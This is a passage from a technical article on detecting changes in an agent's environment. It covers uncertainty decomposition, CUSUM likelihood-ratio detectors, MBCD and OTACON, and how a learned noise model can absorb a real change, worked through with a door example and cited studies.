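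*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) replaces entropy with a variance for each possible outcome and shows that these variances satisfy conditions that the entropy-based measures violate. But *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a uniform belief does not maximise variance. For the untried door, the total variance of 1/4 splits into 1/6 for noise and 1/12 for ignorance, so two thirds counts as noise. A rule that called a situation unfamiliar only when ignorance exceeded noise would treat this door as familiar under either measure. The door would count as unfamiliar under both if the rule only required ignorance to exceed a quarter of the total uncertainty.

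Alamri and colleagues reply that nobody needs to choose the right measure from first principles, because each one follows from a loss function. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy split, and squared error gives the variance split. This answers the charge of incoherence by tracing the differences between measures to different losses, but a designer still has to check that the noise estimate is accurate in the states where the detector will use it.

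The objection about a shared maximum is weaker for predicted door openings, because the mean and variance of a normal distribution are separate parameters. A model that doesn't know the mean doesn't have to predict more noise, though in practice the two estimates can affect each other.

### Do the two estimates measure different things?

Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data. The true noise in the labels was the same throughout, but in three of four cases the noise estimate started high with little data and fell as more was added. In another test, they shrank the images to as little as 3 by 3 pixels. The classifiers' accuracy fell sharply, but the estimates of their ignorance mostly stayed low.

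In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared estimates of noise and ignorance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For all 12 methods that produce both, the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78, where 1 means that both rank the images in the same order. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but they estimated that this accounts for at most 0.45. They concluded that no existing method separates the two. Pairing a method specialised in detecting unfamiliar images with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty did give a correlation of only 0.15.

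de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation doesn't prove failure, since accurate estimates will correlate if the true quantities do. They instead varied one source of uncertainty at a time, changing the amount of training data to alter ignorance and shuffling labels to alter noise. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the ignorance estimate rose as data became scarcer and had a correlation of only 0.015 with the shuffling. The noise estimate tracked the shuffling but also responded strongly to the amount of data, with a correlation of 0.947.

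A noise estimate that is too high in data-poor states hides changes there, and one that is too low causes false alarms. Wimmer and colleagues found that estimates were too high with little data, while de Jong and colleagues usually found that estimates grew as data were added, which suggests that they started too low. Unlike Wimmer and colleagues, de Jong and colleagues trained for more passes when they had less data, to prevent underfitting, so the direction of the error probably depends on how long training lasts.

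Disagreement was the more reliable of the two estimates, which supports using it to decide where to trust the noise estimate, as the rule above does. The findings also suggest caution with pretrained networks. When de Jong and colleagues started all the models in an ensemble from the same pretrained weights, estimated ignorance became very small and the two estimates were almost completely mixed together. A world model built on a shared pretrained image encoder could likewise have low estimated ignorance in a new room. All these results are averages over whole datasets of labelled images, and de Jong and colleagues warn that good separation on average does not guarantee good separation in individual cases, which is what an agent needs.

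### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal ignorance they share. Suppose two doors look identical to the agent's camera, but one opens 0.8 m on average and the other 1.2 m, each with a noise variance of 0.01. If the agent meets them equally often, every model learns a mean of 1.0 m and a variance of 0.05, and D is close to zero. Both doors score 1 on average. If the second door is then restricted to an average of 1.0 m with the same noise, its average score falls to 0.2, so it seems more predictable after the change.

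*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a calibrated model's variance always splits the way it did for the door with the hidden latch, where 0.01 was true noise and 0.04 came from the difference between the doors. One outcome per input isn't enough to separate these two parts, but two independent outcomes are. The method trains a model to predict the second outcome after seeing the first, an approach that *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) introduced for classification. If the model already has the right distribution, seeing the first outcome doesn't improve its prediction of the second.

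With the two doors, seeing the first opening helps the model a great deal in predicting the second. After a first opening of 1.2 m it should predict about 1.2 m, and after 0.8 m it should predict about 0.8 m. The covariance of the predicted pair is (1.2² + 0.8²)/2 − 1.0² = 0.04, which is the part of the variance that comes from confusing the doors. A single door with a true noise variance of 0.05 would give a covariance of zero. Foglia and colleagues also prove that training on the same outcome twice gives a covariance equal to the total variance, 0.05 here, so each training pair must contain two separately observed outcomes.

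Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, which let them measure how far each model's predictions were from the true distribution of labels. In a harder version, they scrambled the centre of each image and added extra classes.

| | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 |
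| Ensemble, harder version | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best paired-prediction model | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Paired prediction, harder version | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate did not change even though its actual error almost tripled.

Real pairs are difficult for an agent to collect. For example, pushing a door twice gives a valid pair only if the first push leaves everything as it was and the rules don't change in between. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024), which generalises the idea to several outcomes per input, names the need for repeated outcomes as its main limitation. A designer with a simulator can collect pairs by returning to exactly the same state and repeating an action with fresh randomness. The designer can then use the pairs to find states where an ensemble's disagreement is too small before relying on that disagreement in a detector.

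## Turning scores into an alarm

Even with a perfect variance estimate, some steps get large scores by chance. If z follows a standard normal distribution, it falls outside ±3 about once in 370 steps. An agent that takes ten steps a second and treats every such step as a change would raise a false alarm about every 37 seconds.

A stricter limit prevents most false alarms but delays the real one. Suppose the agent looks only for pushes that open the door less far than predicted, and accepts one false alarm in 10,000 pushes, which puts the limit at a z of −3.72. After somebody fits the stop, z averages −2, so only about 4% of pushes fall below the limit and the alarm takes 23 pushes on average. By then the agent has seen a long run of values near −2, which would be almost impossible under the old rule, but a test applied to each push separately doesn't use that evidence.

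Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe this one-step test as a Shewhart chart, a standard tool in industrial quality control. No other test with the same false alarm rate has a better chance of detecting a change at the step when it happens. Over several steps, it does worse than tests that also use earlier observations.

### Adding up likelihood ratios

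Adding up evidence requires a score that tends to fall while nothing has changed and to rise afterwards. The log-likelihood ratio does this. It compares the probability p₀ that the old model gave to an observation x with the probability p₁ under some alternative:

ℓ = ln [p₁(x) / p₀(x)].

Before a change, ℓ averages −KL(p₀ ‖ p₁), which is negative. If the alternative is right, ℓ averages KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) after the change, which is positive.

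For the door, the old model predicts an average opening of 1.0 m and the alternative predicts 0.8 m, both with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The ratio simplifies to ℓ = −2 − 2z. An opening of 0.8 m adds 2 nats of evidence for the stop, an opening of 1.0 m subtracts 2 nats, and an opening of 0.9 m leaves the total unchanged.

Since ℓ is the difference between two NLLs, the part of the NLL that comes from noise cancels. If the alternative changes only the door, both models give each frame of the television the same probability, so the television contributes exactly zero to ℓ, however much it flickers.

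The statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, a running sum of this evidence, in 1954:

W ← max(0, W + ℓ), starting from W = 0.

The agent raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Without the floor at zero, the sum would fall by 2 nats per push while the door was unchanged. After 1,000 ordinary pushes it would be near −2,000, and the agent would need about 1,000 pushes against the stop to return to zero. With the floor, W measures the evidence since the most likely moment of change.

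Here is one possible run, with a threshold of 9.21. Somebody fits the stop after the third push.

| Push | Opening (m) | ℓ | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.74 | +3.2 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0.86 | +0.8 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 0.79 | +2.2 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 0.77 | +2.6 | 10.6 (alarm) |

None of these openings has a z below −3, so an agent with a limit of three standard deviations would not have noticed anything.

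### The threshold and the delay

Let α be the highest false alarm rate that the designer accepts, where the rate is 1 divided by the average number of steps between false alarms. A threshold of

h = |ln α|

keeps the rate at or below α if p₀ is correct. For α = 0.0001, or one false alarm in 10,000 steps, h is 9.21. The detection delay, the number of steps between the change and the alarm, is then approximately

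|ln α| / KL(p₁ ‖ p₀).

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains the formula by noting that each observation after the change supplies KL nats of evidence on average, and the alarm needs |ln α| nats. As α approaches zero, no detector can have a shorter worst-case delay than the formula gives. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM reaches this limit. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this as the first optimality result of its kind.

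The formula gives very different delays for the room with the door and the television:

| Change | Evidence per step (nats) | Approximate delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Door's average opening falls from 1.0 m to 0.8 m | 2 | 5 |
| Television's variance doubles | 0.153 | 60 |
| Television's average brightness falls from 50 to 49 | 0.005 | 1,800 |
| Television's average brightness falls by 0.2 | 0.0002 | 46,000 |

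For a shift in the mean, the evidence per step is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. A shift of 0.2 is two standard deviations for the door and a fiftieth of one for the television, so each step gives 10,000 times less evidence for the television. Doubling a normal distribution's variance gives ½(2 − 1 − ln 2) ≈ 0.15 nats per step.

The last row shows where the approximation breaks down. A detector that ignored its data and raised an alarm every 10,000 steps would have the accepted false alarm rate and a much shorter delay than 46,000 steps. The threshold of 9.21 is far too cautious for such a tiny shift because, by a standard approximation, it allows only one false alarm in about 50 million steps. If the designer lowered the threshold until false alarms came once in 10,000 steps, the delay would be about 3,600 steps. It is therefore worth starting with |ln α| as a safe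 threshold, then adjusting it by running the detector on data from the unchanged environment.

For changes as large as the door's, raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and adds little delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Reducing α from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 doubles the threshold and raises the delay for the door from about 5 pushes to about 9.

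The simplest version of the theory assumes independent observations, but an agent's successive states depend on each other. Xie and colleagues describe an extension that replaces p₀ and p₁ with probabilities conditional on the past. A world model supplies these probabilities when it predicts the next state from the current state and action. The average evidence per step then depends on what the agent does. If it pushes the door on one step in 100, the delay is still about 5 pushes, which is about 500 steps.

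### Choosing an alternative

In the example, the agent knew that a changed door would open 0.8 m. Usually, an agent has a model of how its environment behaves now, but not of how it might behave after a change.

If the environment switches between a few known versions, the agent can keep a model of each and run one CUSUM per model. Otherwise, the designer can choose a smallest shift worth detecting, δ standard deviations, and use it as the alternative. With one sum for upward shifts and another for downward ones, each reading needs two. The score for an upward shift is

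ℓ = δz − ½δ².

If the real shift is μ standard deviations, this score averages δμ − ½δ². The door's shift is 2 standard deviations downward, so a detector designed for a downward shift of 2 gains an average of 2 nats per push. A detector designed for a shift of 1 or 3 gains 1.5, and one designed for a shift of 4 gains nothing on average and may never raise the alarm. Guessing too low somewhat delays the alarm, but guessing twice the real shift or more can miss the change entirely, so the designer should guess low.

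Itkin gives a general formula for the delay when the score is not the true log-likelihood ratio. Suppose a score Y averages below zero before the change and above zero afterwards. Let ω be the positive number for which the average of e^(ωY) before the change is 1. The delay is then about |ln α| divided by the product of ω and the average of Y after the change. This product can't exceed the KL divergence, and it equals the divergence only if the score is a rescaled and shifted version of the true log-likelihood ratio. Rescaling a poor score doesn't improve it, because doubling every value of Y doubles its average but halves ω, so the threshold has to double too.

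The loss can be large. Itkin monitored text from language models to detect when made-up claims began. For an average of 100 tokens (short pieces of text) between false alarms, the formula gave a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best learned detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third. Itkin estimated that their scores captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the data. A designer should therefore treat the formula as a lower limit on the delay and measure the actual delay.

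### Bayes-factor surprise

The alternative can also be a broad prior, which spreads its probability over everything that might follow a change. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, define

S_BF = P(x | prior belief) / P(x | current belief).

This ratio is high when the prior predicts an observation better than the agent's current belief does. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compare 18 definitions of surprise in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* and argue that an observation's improbability under the current belief is not enough to detect a change. They show that log S_BF is the NLL under the current belief minus the NLL under the prior, so it is a log-likelihood ratio.

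For the television that shows one of 32 pictures at random, the NLL is 3.47 nats at every step. If the prior also gives each picture a probability of 1/32, S_BF is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the noise adds no evidence of change.

For the door, suppose that the opening after a change has a mean of 1.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. An opening of 0.8 m then gives an S_BF of just 1.4, because this prior is so broad that it predicts 0.8 m only slightly better than the old model does. An opening of 0.6 m gives about 430.

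Liakoni and colleagues prove that this ratio is what an ideal Bayesian learner needs if the environment changes abruptly with a fixed probability p at each step. The learner forms one belief by adding the new observation to everything it knew, and another by starting again from the prior with only the new observation. It then mixes them, giving the fresh start the weight

γ = m S_BF / (1 + m S_BF), where m = p / (1 − p).

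If p is 0.001, the fresh start gets a weight of about 0.1% after the opening of 0.8 m and about 30% after the opening of 0.6 m. When changes are that rare, even an error of four standard deviations does not justify discarding the old model.

An agent can feed the logarithm of S_BF into a CUSUM. With this prior, the stop adds about 0.8 nats per push, so the delay is about 12 pushes instead of 5. Most of the extra delay comes from using the same vague prediction for every push. If the agent updates the alternative using the pushes since the supposed change, the alternative soon predicts about 0.8 m, and the total evidence passes 9.21 after about 6 pushes. Xie and colleagues call this the mixture approach. They also describe a related approach that uses whichever alternative fits the recent data best. In general, both approaches need a separate calculation for each possible moment of change,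 so they can't just update a single running sum. A detector can limit the computation by considering only moments within a recent window.

### Taking MBCD apart

Alegre and colleagues combined a bank of known models with a fixed minimum shift in their detector, MBCD (Model-Based RL Context Detection). They use "context" for one version of the environment. For each context it has met, MBCD keeps an ensemble of five networks and a separate policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions. At every step, it updates a CUSUM for each known context k:

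W_k ← max(0, W_k + ln [p_k(x) / p_current(x)]).

If W_k passes the threshold for some context k, MBCD switches to that context's model and policy. This part is an ordinary CUSUM with learned models in place of the true distributions.

MBCD also needs to notice a context that it has never met, and for this it has an extra sum, W_new. The alternative is a normal distribution with the current model's variances, centred δ predicted standard deviations away from the observation itself in every reading. Let d be the number of readings and S the sum of their squared normalised errors. Both distributions have the same variances, so everything except the exponents cancels. The exponent is −½S for the current model. For the alternative it is −½dδ², because each of the d readings lies exactly δ standard deviations from the centre. The sum therefore grows at each step by

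½(S − dδ²).

W_new is a CUSUM on the normalised error, and it starts to climb only when S exceeds dδ² on average.

This derivation follows the paper's text, which puts the centre "δ standard deviations away". The paper's equation 20 instead multiplies δ by the variance, which cannot be right for readings in arbitrary units. With δ at 2, that would make the level for the door 0.04 instead of 4. An unchanged door's z² averages 1, so the sum would keep climbing. The level for the television would be 400, which its z² would almost never reach.

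Because the alternative moves with the observation, it gives every possible observation the same density. It is therefore not a probability distribution, and the guarantee for a threshold of |ln α| does not apply automatically. But if the errors are normal and the predicted variances are correct, Itkin's formula gives an ω of about 0.98 when δ is 2, so false alarms are nearly as rare as they would be under the guarantee.

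This makes the alarm less sensitive. If an agent monitored only the door, with δ at 2, z² would average 5 after somebody fitted the stop, against a level of 4. The agent would gain half a nat per push and need about 19 pushes at α = 0.0001, compared with 5 for the true likelihood ratio. If it monitored the television as well, the level would be 8 but S would average only 6. The sum would then fall by 1 nat per step on average, and the agent could wait almost indefinitely for the alarm.

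Alegre and colleagues cite a proof that the delay doesn't depend on the number of readings. The result holds when the detector knows the alternative, because unchanged readings then cancel out. In W_new, though, each unchanged reading subtracts an average of 1.5 nats per step when δ is 2.

Their main test used Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state readings plus the reward, so d is 18 and the level is 72. S averages 18 when nothing has changed, so a change must add more than 54 for W_new to climb on average. That takes a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations in every reading or 7.3 in a single one. If one reading shifted by five standard deviations, a true likelihood ratio would gain an average of 12.5 nats per step, while W_new would lose 14.5. The high level does protect against false alarms from overconfident models, because the predicted variances can be almost four times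 too small before W_new begins to climb when nothing has changed.

Alegre and colleagues set the threshold to 100 for the robot, which corresponds to an α of about 10⁻⁴³, and to 1,000 for a simulated maze. Even so, they report that the sums crossed the threshold only a few steps after a change. To pass 100 within five steps, a sum must gain more than 20 nats per step on average, so the changes must have been very large compared with the predicted noise. One likely reason is that the simulated robot moves almost deterministically.

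The changes included disabled or reversed joints and a new target speed, which the detector could pick up from the reward. When an earlier context returned, MBCD usually recognised it and reused the old model and policy. In a test where the context changed every 25 steps, its total reward stayed close to that of an agent that was told of each change immediately. In another test, where random joints failed every 100 steps, MBCD got more reward than two methods that learn in advance how to adapt quickly, though its results varied more between runs.

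However, MBCD did not separate every context. It used the same model for the default condition and for one with a wind that pushed against the robot. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind did not change the transitions significantly and that one policy worked well in both conditions. That was acceptable for an agent meant to earn reward, but it would count as a miss for one meant to report changes in the environment. The size of the level suggests how such a miss could happen. A wind that shifted all 18 readings by one standard deviation would add 9 nats per step to a true likelihood ratio, yet W_new would fall by 18.

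### Standardising by recent history

Yang's detector for the walking robot under doubled gravity doesn't use a predicted variance. It takes DreamerV3's dynamics loss, the KL divergence between inferred and predicted codes, subtracts the average of this loss over a trailing window, divides by the standard deviation over the same window, and feeds the result, z, into

W ← max(0, W + z − 0.5), with an alarm when W exceeds 8.

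This is the CUSUM for an upward shift of one standard deviation. The detector receives one value every 100 frames. The window holds 100 values and ends five values before the current one, and the detector can't raise an alarm during its first 60 values. Yang also tried the one-step surprise on fresh transitions but found it too weak and noisy to trigger the alarm reliably.

The delays of 200 to 1,000 frames span two to ten values. The loss must jump by an average of about 4.5 standard deviations to raise an alarm after two values, and by about 1.3 to raise one after ten.

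If the values were independent and normal, a threshold of 8 would allow at most one false alarm in about 3,000 values, or 300,000 frames. The losses probably meet neither condition, because the model is still learning and the detector smooths them. The experiments are also too short to check the rate. Runs lasted about 40,000 frames before the change, leaving about 340 values each after the warm-up. Three runs without a false alarm are compatible with any rate below roughly one in 340 values. The three seeds shared the same trained model, so they were not independent tests of it. Yang ran the full loop with the detector only on doubled gravity.

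A trailing window adapts to the agent's slow learning, but it gives a single standard deviation for all recent losses. If the robot enters the television room after a long time in a quiet corridor, and its latent code records the static, the loss jumps and the detector raises a false alarm. After a long time in front of the television, the window's standard deviation is large, so a change to the door is harder to detect. A variance predicted for each state and action would handle both cases. The window also fills with losses from after the change, so a detector that has not yet raised an alarm may miss the change.

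After an alarm, Yang's agent deletes all but its most recent 10,000 stored transitions and keeps its model. When the detector triggered the deletion, this raised the return (the total reward in an episode) by about 203 points between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after gravity doubled, compared with an agent that kept training on everything. But when gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept its old data recovered to a return of about 900, compared with about 716 for the agent that deleted data. An alarm that triggers deletion can therefore lower the return even when the change is real, so the response should depend on the size of the change.

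### Monitoring surprisal in a smart home

*Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, describes OTACON, a detector with no explicit alternative. OTACON fits a probability model to sensor data from a home before any change, then keeps the model fixed. It computes each new record's surprisal, which is the NLL under that model. A separate change-point detector looks for a lasting shift in surprisal and estimates when it began, so that the system can discard older data. Because this second detector compares surprisal with its earlier level, a constant noise floor does not trigger an alarm.

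The data came from motion, door, light and temperature sensors in real homes, and the task was to recognise what the resident was doing. Each trial lasted 200 days, with a change at some point between days 30 and 50. The researchers ran 90 trials for each of eight changes, and OTACON's developers did not know the changes in advance.

| Change | Detected, with no earlier false alarm | Trials with a false alarm | Average delay when detected (days) |
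|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors in the home | 91% | 9% | 0.9 |
| Data from a different resident | 90% | 2% | 6.5 |
| Resident's behaviour months later | 94% | 3% | 13.5 |
| Brief false departures from home | 87% | 0% | 18.7 |
| Motion sensors also trigger at random | 57% | 11% | 36.5 |
| Daily activities speeded up | 22% | 0% | 48.2 |
| Sensors in one room switched off | 17% | 1% | 95.2 |
| Extra sensors switched on | 17% | 0% | 103.0 |

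Holder and colleagues point out that the three changes with the lowest detection rates hardly affected how well the system recognised activities, so there was little need for it to respond. That explanation does not cover the random triggering of motion sensors, which was itself an increase in noise and did reduce performance at first. They suggest that a uniform increase in noise across all the motion sensors is harder to detect than new behaviour that affects only some of them.

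Holder and colleagues also tested two standard drift detectors. One monitors the error rate of the activity classifier, and it raised false alarms in at least 76% of trials for every type of change, even after tuning. The other checks each feature separately for a change from its earlier distribution. It detected the random triggering in 90% of trials and raised false alarms in 9%, both better than OTACON. But for five of the other changes, it raised false alarms in 63% to 88% of trials. Holder and colleagues attribute OTACON's lower false alarm rate to its scoring of whole records under a joint model.

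They justify monitoring surprisal by noting that two models are identical if every possible observation has the same probability under both. But OTACON never has a model of the new environment to compare with the old one. It has only the old model's scores on new data, and different data can receive the same scores. For example, the swing door's scores stay the same when it starts opening only to the left. A CUSUM whose alternative is a door that always opens to the left would gain ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per push and raise the alarm after about 13 pushes at α = 0.0001.

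## How a learned noise model can hide a real change

A detector that scores new observations against an old model relies on that model's variance staying fixed. But many agents keep training, and a model that has learned the usual size of its errors can also learn the size of the errors a change causes. In this effect, called variance absorption, the predicted variance grows until the normalised error looks normal, so the detector raises no alarm even though the rules have changed. Statisticians have measured similar effects in other kinds of model for decades, but there is little direct evidence from learned world models. The figures for the door in this section are therefore calculations, and measurements appear with the study they come from.

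### Training on data from after the change

After somebody installs the stop, the door's average z² is 5. Training can reduce the loss by moving the predicted mean from 1.0 m to 0.8 m or by widening the predicted variance from 0.01 to 0.05. The stop added 2 nats to the average NLL. Correcting the mean removes all of them, while widening the variance alone removes about 1.2. But widening the variance alone also brings the average z² back to 1, and it slows the correction of the mean, because the gradient for the mean is the error divided by the variance and so falls from 0.2/0.01 = 20 to 0.2/0.05 = 4.

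In practice both adapt at once. Suppose that plain gradient descent adjusts the mean and the logarithm of the variance directly, with a learning rate of 0.01 and only data from after the change. Suppose also that the designer has scaled the readings so that ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1. Converted back to metres, the average course is as follows:

| Training steps since the stop | Predicted opening (m) | Predicted variance (m²) | Average z² |
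|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.016 | 1.8 |
| 125 | 0.89 | 0.018 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.015 | 0.7 |

After 125 steps the score looks normal, although the mean has moved only a little over halfway to its new value. The score then drops below 1 because the variance takes longer to shrink than the mean takes to reach that value.

The mean adapts first when the predicted variance is small in the units used for training. If the model trains on metres, the predicted variance of 0.01 makes the gradient for the mean so large that one step corrects it, and the variance hardly moves. If it trains on millimetres, the same variance is 10,000 and the steps for the mean are tiny. The variance then grows and brings the average z² back near 1 within 500 steps, while the mean would need millions. The mean also has an advantage if the loss does not divide its gradient by the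 variance, as in β-NLL with β at 1. Results with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's steps, differ but still depend on the units.

If the mean adapts first, the model becomes correct again, and its variance stays narrow enough to detect the next change. The score still returns to 1, so the alarm has to come before then. With one training step per push, the alarm easily comes in time for the stop, which a well-designed CUSUM detects in about five pushes. A shift of half a standard deviation takes about 74 pushes to detect even if the model doesn't change, and by then training has removed about half of the error.

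Agents usually train on a memory of past experience, which still contains the old rule. If a fraction f of the remembered pushes date from after the stop, even a perfectly trained model predicts a mean of 1 − 0.2f with a variance of

0.01 + 0.04 f(1 − f).

New pushes then have an average z² of about 3.1 when f is a tenth, 1.9 when it is a quarter and 1 when it is a half. This happens even when training succeeds, because the model accurately fits a memory that contains data from two rules.

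### When the mean cannot follow

In the example above, the mean eventually reaches 0.8 m. The variance can absorb a change permanently if something keeps the mean from moving while the variance stays free to adjust, such as the strong penalty on the mean that Wong-Toi and colleagues studied.

In an extreme case, a model must predict the same mean for two doors but can give each its own variance. Both doors open 1.0 m until a stop limits one of them to 0.6 m. Training on squared error would move the shared mean to 0.8 m, leaving large errors for both doors. NLL training instead settles at a mean of 0.97 m, with a variance of 0.011 for the unchanged door and 0.149 for the other. Both doors now have an average z² of 1, so further training doesn't change the predictions. The stop shortened the second door's opening by four of its true standard deviations, but the higher predicted variance makes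 the change look like noise.

The loss settles there because it divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so the unchanged door counts about 14 times as much as the changed one. The same imbalance left part of the sine curve badly fitted. Seitzer and colleagues note that some researchers regard this weighting as an advantage because it lets a network ignore outliers. That helps if the outliers are noise, but the first observations after a change look like outliers too.

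A different loss reduces the force of each surprise without removing the problem. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) points out that a single large error can dominate a training step under NLL and inflate the noise estimate. It uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead, which penalises large errors roughly in proportion to their size and not to their square. Under NLL, the gradient for the predicted standard deviation s is (1 − z²)/s. Under CRPS it is

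2φ(z) − 1/√π,

where φ is the standard normal density, so it always lies between −0.56 and 0.23. If the door jams completely, z is −10, and the push towards a wider variance is 33 times as strong under NLL as it is at a z of −2. Under CRPS it is only 1.2 times as strong. In the paper's experiments, CRPS kept training finite for every system tested, while gradients under the logarithmic score could be orders of magnitude larger.

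The smaller steps still lead to a larger variance. If the mean stays at 1.0 m after the stop, the variance that minimises the average CRPS is about 0.063, larger than the 0.05 that minimises the NLL. The average z² would end at about 0.8.

### Training on many different worlds

A designer may train a model in varied environments so that it copes with more of them. Suppose that half the training rooms had a door that opened 1.0 m and half a door that opened 0.8 m, with nothing to tell the rooms apart. As with the hidden latch, the best single prediction is 0.9 m with a variance of 0.02. The average squared error is also 0.02 in either kind of room, so z² averages 1. If somebody fits the stop in a 1.0 m room, so that the door now opens only 0.8 m, the average z² stays at 1.

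The average of z still goes from +0.71 to −0.71, so a detector that tracks this average would detect the shift within a few pushes. If the training worlds covered a broader range, with average openings spread evenly between 0.5 m and 1.5 m, the predicted variance would be about 0.093. The average z² would then be 0.11 before the stop and 0.54 after it, so a detector that flags only scores well above 1 would miss the fivefold rise.

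A model with a memory of the current episode can do better, because the first pushes show which kind of room it is in. After one opening of 1.0 m, the probability that this is a 1.0 m room is 88%, and after three it is over 99%, so the predicted variance shrinks back to about 0.01. What happens when the stop arrives then depends on whether rooms ever changed within a training episode.

- If they never did, ten openings of 1.0 m amount to about 20 nats of evidence for that kind of room. The model needs about ten openings of 0.8 m to reverse its conclusion, and z² averages close to 5 for most of that time.
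- If a room had a 10% chance of switching before each push, the model always allows for a switch. The first push after the stop has an average z² of 3.1, and after a typical opening of 0.8 m the next push averages about 1.1.

In the second case the model has learned that rooms switch, and its predictions correctly allow for it. A switch then shows up in the model's estimate of the current room, but it shows up in the prediction error for only a push or so. If a rule switches often enough, the model treats the switches as noise, as it does with the hidden latch that flips every few pushes. An agent that has to report switches would still miss them if it watched only z².

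### A variance that grows after each surprise

Some models predict more noise after a large error. Economists use such models for share prices and exchange rates, where calm and turbulent periods alternate. The standard one is GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), which in its simplest form updates the variance at each step by

s² ← ω + α e² + β s²,

where e is the latest error. The sum α + β is the persistence. If it is close to 1, a burst of large errors keeps the predicted variance high for a long time.

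Suppose that a model of this kind describes the door, with settings that give a long-run variance of 0.01 before the stop. Afterwards the squared error averages 0.05, and the variance settles at a new average of (ω + 0.05α)/(1 − β). With α at 0.2, the results are:

| Persistence | Average predicted variance after the stop | Average squared error divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.023 | 2.1 |
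| 0.9 | 0.037 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.048 | 1.04 |

The noise model absorbs a change quickly. With a persistence of 0.9, the average variance has passed 0.03 after five pushes. The model absorbs the change almost completely when persistence is close to 1, and changes in the data move the estimated persistence towards 1.

Lamoureux and Lastrapes (1990), in *Persistence in Variance, Structural Change, and the GARCH Model*, asked whether economists overstated persistence because they ignored lasting shifts in variance. They found, in both daily share returns and simulations, that the estimates were sensitive to such shifts. Krämer and Tameze Azamo (2006), in *Structural Change and long memory in the GARCH(1,1)-model*, collected published estimates from daily data and found that persistence tended to be higher in longer samples. It was 0.73 for a sample of 358 days, 0.83 for one of 750 days, and 0.94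 to 0.99 for several of 1,245 days. A longer period is more likely to contain a change, and the length of the period seems to matter more than the number of observations, since about 3,000 hourly observations gave only 0.4 to 0.7.

Those studies mostly concerned shifts in the level of volatility. Krämer and Tameze Azamo studied a shift in the mean, which is closer to the example of the door with the stop. They simulated 1,000 series per setting with a true persistence of 0.6, shifted the mean halfway through, and fitted a GARCH model without accounting for the shift. The estimated persistence rose rapidly towards 1 as the shift grew, and they also gave a proof for one estimation method. The estimate rises because large squared values follow one another after the shift and small ones before it, which looks like long-lasting volatility.

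The paper's definition of the errors as deviations from the overall average does not fit, because with a shift exactly in the middle, both halves would have equally large errors and there would be no clustering. The simulations presumably used the squared observations themselves, as another passage in the paper implies. The door does produce the clustering, because its squared errors against the old prediction rise from 0.01 to 0.05. There is also evidence from real data. Zhang reports that Krämer and two colleagues found that the apparent long memory in squared German share returns disappeared once they accounted for shifting means.

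A recurrent world model, whose predictions depend on what happened earlier in the episode, could learn to predict higher variance after large errors if such errors came in clusters during training. It would then raise its predicted variance after a real change even with frozen weights, so the change could still be mistaken for noise.

### Predicted variance in unfamiliar states

A change can also take the agent to states where the predicted variance is unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) explains that the training loss doesn't constrain the predicted variance away from the training data. In practice, the variance occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity in new states, though the paper doesn't report how often.

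The effect on a detector depends on whether the predicted variance is too high or too low. Suppose the door hits the stop, bounces back and comes to rest at an angle the model has never seen, and the agent pushes again. If the predicted standard deviation there is 1 m, a changed door with an average squared error of 0.05 m² scores only 0.05, so it looks unusually predictable. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.01 m, the same error scores 500, but an unchanged door would score 100 from its ordinary scatter alone.

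The paper's remedy is to keep the variance between its lowest and highest values on the training data, using a smooth function instead of an abrupt cut-off. This rules out extremes but still leaves a wide range. If the doors in training had standard deviations between 0.05 m and 0.3 m, the changed door could score anywhere from 0.6 to 20 and an unchanged one anywhere from 0.1 to 4. Discounting unfamiliar states, identified by ensemble disagreement, avoids the false alarms, but the agent's only evidence of the change is then its pushes from familiar states.

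### Normalising by a window that contains the change

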